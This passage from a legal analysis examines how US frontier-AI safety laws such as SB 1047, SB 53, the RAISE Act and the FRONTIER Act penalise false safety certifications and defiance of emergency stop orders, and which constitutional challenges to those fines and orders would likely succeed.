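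The closest American precedent is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify financial reports, with up to 10 years in prison for a knowing violation and 20 for a willful one. Many companies responded by asking lower-ranking managers to certify their own parts of the accounts first. Convictions have been harder to get. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the law, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The law seems to have had more effect through internal certifications than through prison sentences. Financial accounts follow detailed rules, but developers still disagree about how to test a frontier model, so the precedent fits certifying that a test took place better than certifying that a model is safe.

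### False statements in the later laws

SB 53, the rewritten RAISE Act and SB 315 put the duty to be truthful on the company and set civil penalties for breaking it. The rule in California's SB 53 covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models and about following its framework. Unlike perjury, it does not require the state to prove that anyone knew the statement was false. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable, so a company that carelessly but honestly reports a test it never ran can still owe a fine.

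Section 4(e) of the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It applies only to the transparency report, so it would not cover a false claim in a blog post. It also applies only if the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, although few knowing falsehoods would meet that test.

| Text | Statement covered | State of mind | Sanction in the text |
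|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Officer's sworn certification | Knows it is false | Perjury: two to four years in prison |
| SB 1047, final | Officer's unsworn statement | None stated | Compute-based fine, with harm condition |
| SB 53, rewritten RAISE Act, SB 315 | Company's statements about following its framework | No knowledge needed; reasonable good faith excused | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |
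| FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | Transparency report | Knowing; reasonable good faith excused | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | Disclosure statement | None stated | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(p) | Very large developer's report on how it responded to an assessment | None stated, but the falsehood must be material | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(o) | Verification organization's reports and opinions | Knowing | No fine; possible loss of license |

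The FRONTIER Act requires personal signatures from outsiders. The lead auditor must certify the results of the annual audit. The person leading the verification organization's assessment must certify that its report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. No officer of the developer has to certify the transparency report. Outsiders have less reason to lie, but they may not know that the company skipped a test, and the chief technology officer can avoid signing anything.

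Existing criminal laws can still apply to false reports. Under the general federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. section 1001, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency risks up to five years in prison, whether or not the statement is sworn. A deliberate lie in a report to the Under Secretary of Commerce would probably qualify. New York also makes it a crime to offer a false instrument for filing with a public office. Such laws apply more clearly to reports filed with the government than to documents a company only posts on its website, where SB 53 has developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports. A state drafter who wants the existing crimes to apply should require developers to file those documents too, and should require an officer to sign them so that prosecutors can identify who made the statement.

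### Prison for defying an emergency order

Section 8(m)(3) of the FRONTIER Act applies to anyone who "willfully violates" an emergency order, or who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, a fine of $1 million per violation, or both. The wording covers an executive who tells engineers to release a model despite the order, and it could cover an investor who persuades the company to ignore the order. In federal criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, so an engineer who released the model without having heard of the order would have a good defense.

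The company's criminal fine is smaller than the civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, although general federal sentencing law can allow a fine of twice the gain from an offense. The prison term matters more to an executive than the fine does.

The crime of knowingly violating an emergency order avoids most of the objections to the perjury clause. An emergency order names the model and describes the restrictions, whereas an officer signing a certification had to describe uncertain risks. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew of the order and violated it, or got someone else to violate it, but would not have to prove what anyone believed about biological weapons.

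A perjury law punishes lying, so a developer could release a dangerous model without committing perjury if it described the danger accurately. Section 8(m)(3) can deter the launch directly because it can make the release itself a crime, but only after the Secretary of Commerce has issued an order. Without one, an executive can approve a reckless launch without risking prison under this section.

Defendants would also struggle to argue that the Secretary was wrong. Section 8(k)(5) bars any challenge to a final order's validity in an enforcement action. It does not mention provisional orders, but courts generally cannot review those until a final order exists. An executive could therefore be prosecuted for defying a provisional order whose factual basis no judge had examined. A drafter could reduce that risk by limiting prison to violations of final orders, but prison would then not deter violations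 in the first weeks, when a developer is most likely to rush out a release. Quick court review of provisional orders would work better.

### The officer who signs

Suppose the July 2024 text of SB 1047 is in force and the developer launches on day 14 without the biological-weapons test. On day 40, its chief technology officer certifies that the company followed its protocol, which required the test before release. What the officer knew decides the case:

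- If the officer approved skipping the test, the certification is a lie about an important fact. With a supporting email or test log, prosecutors would have a strong perjury case.
- If the head of safety falsely told the officer that staff had run the test, the officer made an honest mistake. The head of safety signed nothing, so a case against that person would be harder.
- If the officer never asked, section 125 might make a flat assertion criminal. The officer would also have had to describe what they checked, and would have had to either invent a review or admit there was none.
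- If the officer sincerely believed that another test covered the same risk, there is no perjury, even if every outside expert disagrees.

The officer could also admit in the certification that the company skipped the test. That admission would be evidence for a civil suit but not a crime. If the officer refused to sign, the company would breach its duty to file. Either choice protects the officer from a perjury charge, and either could come as late as a month after the public has started using the model.

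Before launch, the attorney general could still use the coming deadline. On day 2, the office could write to the chief technology officer, describe the employee's report and ask whether staff had run the test. The officer could then no longer claim ignorance of the report, and would have a personal reason to get the test done or delay the launch. The letter might work even on an officer who thought the test was unnecessary. But it would also tip off the company, which could publish the model's weights early.

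Under SB 53, the company could owe up to $1 million for falsely claiming in the same letter that it had run the test, but no officer would have to sign a statement about it. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary served an order on March 1, 2027, as in the earlier example, and the officer told staff to launch on March 8 anyway, the officer could face 10 years in prison. If the Secretary did nothing, launching on March 8 would not be a crime under the act. The threat of prison is most useful in the open-weights variant, because an order served after the release would come too late.

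A drafter could make an officer's signature useful before release by moving the filing deadline to before launch and narrowing what the officer swears to. The officer would file a sworn list of the tests in the company's framework and the date staff completed each one. Nobody would have to predict what the model might do, which answers the strongest objection from 2024. If the bill also made filing a condition of release, an attorney general could go to court over a missing list before the model was released.

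## Constitutional limits on fines and stop orders

A developer can also argue that the fine or stop order itself violates the Constitution. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on such a challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and the federal bills had not become law. The strength of each argument therefore depends on older cases about film censors, pork, coal mines and encryption software.

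### Is blocking a release a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such a ban is unconstitutional, even where the government could punish the same speech afterward. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the censor must go to court promptly and prove its case there, and any ban before the ruling must be brief.

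These rules apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. The argument that publishing weights is speech comes from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish his encryption program, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that its source code was speech. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that this opinion has no legal force, because the full court withdrew it and the government settled. But the Sixth Circuit also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, and that ruling stands. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns.

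Rozenshtein answers that programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas, but nobody can read billions of weights, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He allows for exceptions where a ban might violate users' right to run a model, or where someone publishes weights as a political protest. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They still classify restrictions on open release, or on access through a company's servers, as a prior restraint.

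If a court decides that model weights are speech, the government has a good fallback argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court may now consider when the First Amendment covers code. In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printed guns, and in August the company asked the Supreme Court to resolve a disagreement among appeals courts on that question.

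A paid service raises a different question because customers receive text, not weights. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed social media companies' control over their feeds. xAI made a similar claim in April 2026 when it sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, calling the development of a model an "expressive act" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*).

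There is little case law on AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. That ruling does not bind other courts.

If a model's output is speech, the type of danger behind a stop order matters. An order to stop a model that hacks computers on its own concerns conduct, but an order based on a biological-weapons test looks more like a rule about content, because the test measures what the model tells people. The government can still win such cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied stricter review to a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice because the ban restricted speech, but upheld it.

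In the hypothetical case, the government's best answer is that it is delaying a product until the developer runs a safety test, not suppressing any topic or opinion, and that customers can keep using the older models. The developer could reply that blocking biology questions would be enough. That objection is serious when the model is offered as a service, since the developer can add a filter and repair it later, but much weaker when the weights are published, because users can often remove the safeguards.

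### Who has to go to court first

If a court treats a release as fully protected speech, a provisional order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act faces a serious risk of being struck down. *Freedman* requires the government to go to court promptly, but section 8 keeps most claims out of court for up to 45 days. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading into it a 14-day deadline for the government to start a court case. A judge could not easily do the same here, because section 8 expressly rules out early review.

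*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) exempts content-neutral permit rules from *Freedman*'s procedure, so the government would argue that its order is content-neutral. It could also cite a case from Washington, D.C., where section 8 sends all challenges. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024) describes how the appeals court there rejected a claim by a computer science professor and an inventor that a copyright law against breaking digital locks was a prior restraint.

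A court injunction is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge because a judge has already looked at the evidence, but issuing it without notice makes it more vulnerable. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a 10-day order against a political rally because officials had not tried to notify the organizers. Evidence that a developer would publish its weights early if warned could therefore also help defend the constitutionality of an order without notice.

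The state's position is strongest when it enforces a promise. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a newspaper named a source after promising not to, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the source from suing. A developer that wrote "We will not release a model until it has completed the test" has made a similar promise. SB 53 did not require that sentence, though the developer would reply that the statute forced it to write a framework.

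### Could a disclosure ruling remove the duty?

A court could also undermine the framework laws indirectly. If it held that a state cannot make a developer publish its framework, the duty to follow the framework might become invalid too, leaving an attorney general with nothing to enforce.

The closest case is xAI's suit against California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests a court might apply to such a law:

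- Strict scrutiny requires a narrowly tailored law and a compelling reason for it. Laws rarely survive.
- The *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech requires a substantial interest and a law no more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test permits a requirement to disclose facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

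In March 2026, a federal judge applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech and refused xAI's request to block California's AB 2013, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). A broad ruling for xAI could affect SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

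In another November ruling, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The ruling suggests which disclosure requirements the court might block, and a summary of a model's catastrophic risks looks more like a climate-risk report than a count of emissions.

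The framework duty is the one an injunction would most likely enforce, and it is easier to defend than the duty to publish risk assessments. In a 2024 case about social media companies, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require the companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. A framework is also an existing policy, and the developer chooses its wording. SB 1047's testing duty was even easier to defend, since a company can run a test without publishing anything.

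A drafter can reduce the danger by putting testing, compliance and publication in separate sections and stating that each remains in force if a court strikes down another. The House text of the FRONTIER Act has no such clause. Even without one, federal courts usually leave the rest of a statute in force when they strike down part of it, so a successful challenge could remove the federal disclosure duties while section 9 continued to bar the states from replacing them.

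### Stopping a launch before a hearing

Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government end a man's disability benefits before a full hearing. It told courts to weigh three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which extra procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those procedures.

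In an emergency, the government can often act before holding a hearing, but it must hold one soon afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that shut dangerous mines immediately, partly because officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days and the company could then go to court. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days because his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but found a due process violation because the law did not ensure a prompt hearing afterward.

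Section 8 is easier to defend than New York's law because the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the developer's application. The government could also cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), which upheld the suspension of a bank president under a law that allowed up to 90 days between the request for a hearing and the decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, whereas under section 8 nobody outside the government has to agree with the Secretary before the order takes effect.

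Under *Mathews*, the developer in the invented case has a large interest, because a 45-day order could cost it about $257 million. If a judge reviewed provisional orders after a week and lifted a mistaken one, the developer would avoid the remaining 38 days, saving about $217 million. If one order in five is mistaken and the judge would catch half of the mistakes, early review would save about $22 million per order, averaged over all orders, valid and mistaken. The government would weigh against this the risk that a judge wrongly lifts a valid order and allows the release of a dangerous model. A standard of review that defers to the government would keep that risk low.

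A court would probably uphold an order issued without notice when a launch is days away and the Secretary has real evidence of danger. The government's best argument for delaying court review is that due process does not always require immediate review by a judge, and that the developer can get an agency hearing in the meantime. The weak points are that the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and that the "adequate evidence" standard is undefined.

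A developer would try to get into court sooner through section 8(k)(7), the exception for constitutional claims, by arguing that section 8 is unconstitutional as applied to its model. The government would answer that the developer is really disputing the evidence. Courts are reluctant to find that Congress has closed off constitutional claims, so the developer might get an early hearing on its rights but not on whether the Secretary got the facts right.

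Prison for defying a provisional order is harder to defend. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not base a criminal conviction on an earlier deportation order if the defendants had had no meaningful chance of court review of that order. A prosecuted executive would rely on this case, and the government would reply that the executive could have obeyed the order and waited for the hearing.

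Vagueness was another due process problem raised by the first RAISE Act. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* complained that lawmakers never specified what makes a risk "unreasonable". A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, but courts are more lenient when it regulates businesses and carries only civil penalties. Federal laws on chemicals and consumer products have also used "unreasonable risk" for decades. A vagueness challenge would therefore probably fail unless the court decided that the law restricted speech, because courts demand more precision from such laws.

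### The June 2026 order

The export controls on Anthropic's models nearly tested some of these questions. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the order arrived without warning in a letter on June 12 and that the Commerce Department lifted it on June 30. Burnside, a lawyer, predicted that someone would "almost certainly" challenge the order on due process grounds.

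One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web (2026)). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

The main dispute was about what the export rules allow. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce read the rules too broadly when it treated a foreign user's access as an export, because a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights or the code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Section 8 would settle most of this dispute by giving the Secretary clear authority, but the constitutional questions would remain. The episode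 also shows how a short order can escape review. The order lasted 18 days, and a provisional order under section 8 could last more than twice as long.

### When a fine is too large

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was legal, and he could have taken it out if he had declared it. The government sought all of it, but the Supreme Court refused, holding that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. The sentencing guidelines capped the fine at $5,000, and the only harm was that the government lacked some information.

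*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied the Eighth Amendment's limit on excessive fines to the states. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that limit protects corporations, but California's highest court considered the limit in a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The court weighed the defendant's blameworthiness, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties under similar laws, and what the defendant could afford.

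Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case skips the test, launches the model, and later shows that it was harmless. Under the July 2024 text of SB 1047, the developer could owe $50 million. It would argue that, like the traveler, it failed to produce information but hurt nobody. It would also argue that the formula is based on the price of computing power instead of the seriousness of the breach, so the cap falls as training gets cheaper.

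The government would answer that creating a serious risk is itself a grave offense, which is why the law punishes drunk drivers who get home safely. The traveler stood to lose all the cash he was carrying, which was over 70 times the maximum fine, whereas $50 million is 0.25% of this developer's annual revenue. A judge could also impose less than the cap. The government would probably win at $50 million, but the case would be closer at $150 million for a second harmless breach. The harm condition in the final bill made the fine easier to defend.

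The $1 million caps in the enacted laws are very unlikely to fail this test. Daily fines can grow much larger, reaching $365 million after a year under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer can stop them from accruing by complying. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum of $1 million a day is more open to challenge because the judge could not reduce it for a harmless mistake, even if a laboratory had $30 million and would lose it all in a month.

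### Why the fines go through court

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud in a proceeding before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and the claim resembled a common-law fraud suit.

An agency could argue that failing to run a safety test does not resemble any common-law claim. *Atlas Roofing* (1977) let the workplace safety agency itself impose fines for breaches of new statutory duties, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule it. But a developer would compare that failure to negligence, and a false transparency report closely resembles fraud.

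The FRONTIER Act avoids the jury-trial problem because an attorney general has to sue for every fine, so the developer can ask for a jury. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury decides whether the defendant broke the law and the judge sets the amount. Having to sue makes the fine less vulnerable to constitutional challenge but slower to impose. The jury right doesn't slow stop orders or injunctions, since neither requires the developer to pay money.

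The federal jury right doesn't bind state courts. In *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020), California's highest court held that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the unfair competition law. Courts have not decided whether defendants would have that right under SB 53. State attorneys general usually collect penalties by suing, and that practice probably explains the state laws' use of courts better than *Jarkesy* does.

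### Can one state stop a national launch?

A California court order blocking a launch could also keep the model from people in Texas, so the developer would argue that only Congress can regulate the national market. xAI complained in its Colorado suit that a "patchwork" of state rules hampers innovation (Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law*, 2026). President Trump has ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" (AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

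*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) is the states' best precedent. California banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Producers said the law would force farmers across the country to change how they raise pigs. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states. A state may set conditions for selling in its own market if it treats local and outside companies alike, as all these AI laws do.

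The developer could still make two arguments. The first is that the burden on national commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit, but few judges would accept this for an $80 million delay that might prevent an epidemic. The second, better argument is that a state may not directly regulate sales that take place entirely outside its borders. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California royalty on art resales as it applied to sales outside the state.

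An order covering only the state's residents would avoid that problem for a paid service, since a company can block users by location, though imperfectly. The company might still choose to delay the whole launch. Such an order would not work for published weights, because Californians could download the files from a server anywhere. The state would then have to argue that a nationwide order is the only way to protect its residents.

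California can also argue that it is regulating a decision made within its borders, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. New York and Illinois often cannot make this argument, so a New York judge's order forbidding a San Francisco company to serve customers in Texas would be harder to defend. A federal order does not raise this issue, because Congress has power over interstate commerce.

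### The remedies ranked by legal exposure

This ranking runs from the remedy most likely to fail in court to the least likely, assuming the government has decent evidence and no one has been hurt yet.

| Rank | Remedy | Most serious challenge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prison for defying a provisional order | No earlier court review of the order | Vulnerable |
| 2 | Provisional emergency order | Prior restraint; no early court review of the facts | Fails if the release is fully protected speech; otherwise probably survives |
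| 3 | State injunction against a nationwide launch by an out-of-state developer | Regulates sales elsewhere | Survives if limited to residents; uncertain for published weights |
| 4 | Final emergency order | Prior restraint | Probably survives if the order is narrow |
| 5 | Injunction under a deployment prohibition | Prior restraint; vagueness | Probably survives |
| 6 | Large fine without harm | Excessive fine | Depends on the amount and whether a judge can reduce it |
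| 7 | Injunction enforcing a precise framework promise | Loss of the framework duty in a disclosure case | Likely survives |
| 8 | Fine of up to $1 million for breaking a framework | Same | Very likely survives |

Early court review of provisional orders would help with the first two remedies, because an executive would have had a chance to contest the order and the government would come much closer to meeting the requirements of *Freedman*. To meet them fully, the bill would have to require the Secretary to start the court case.
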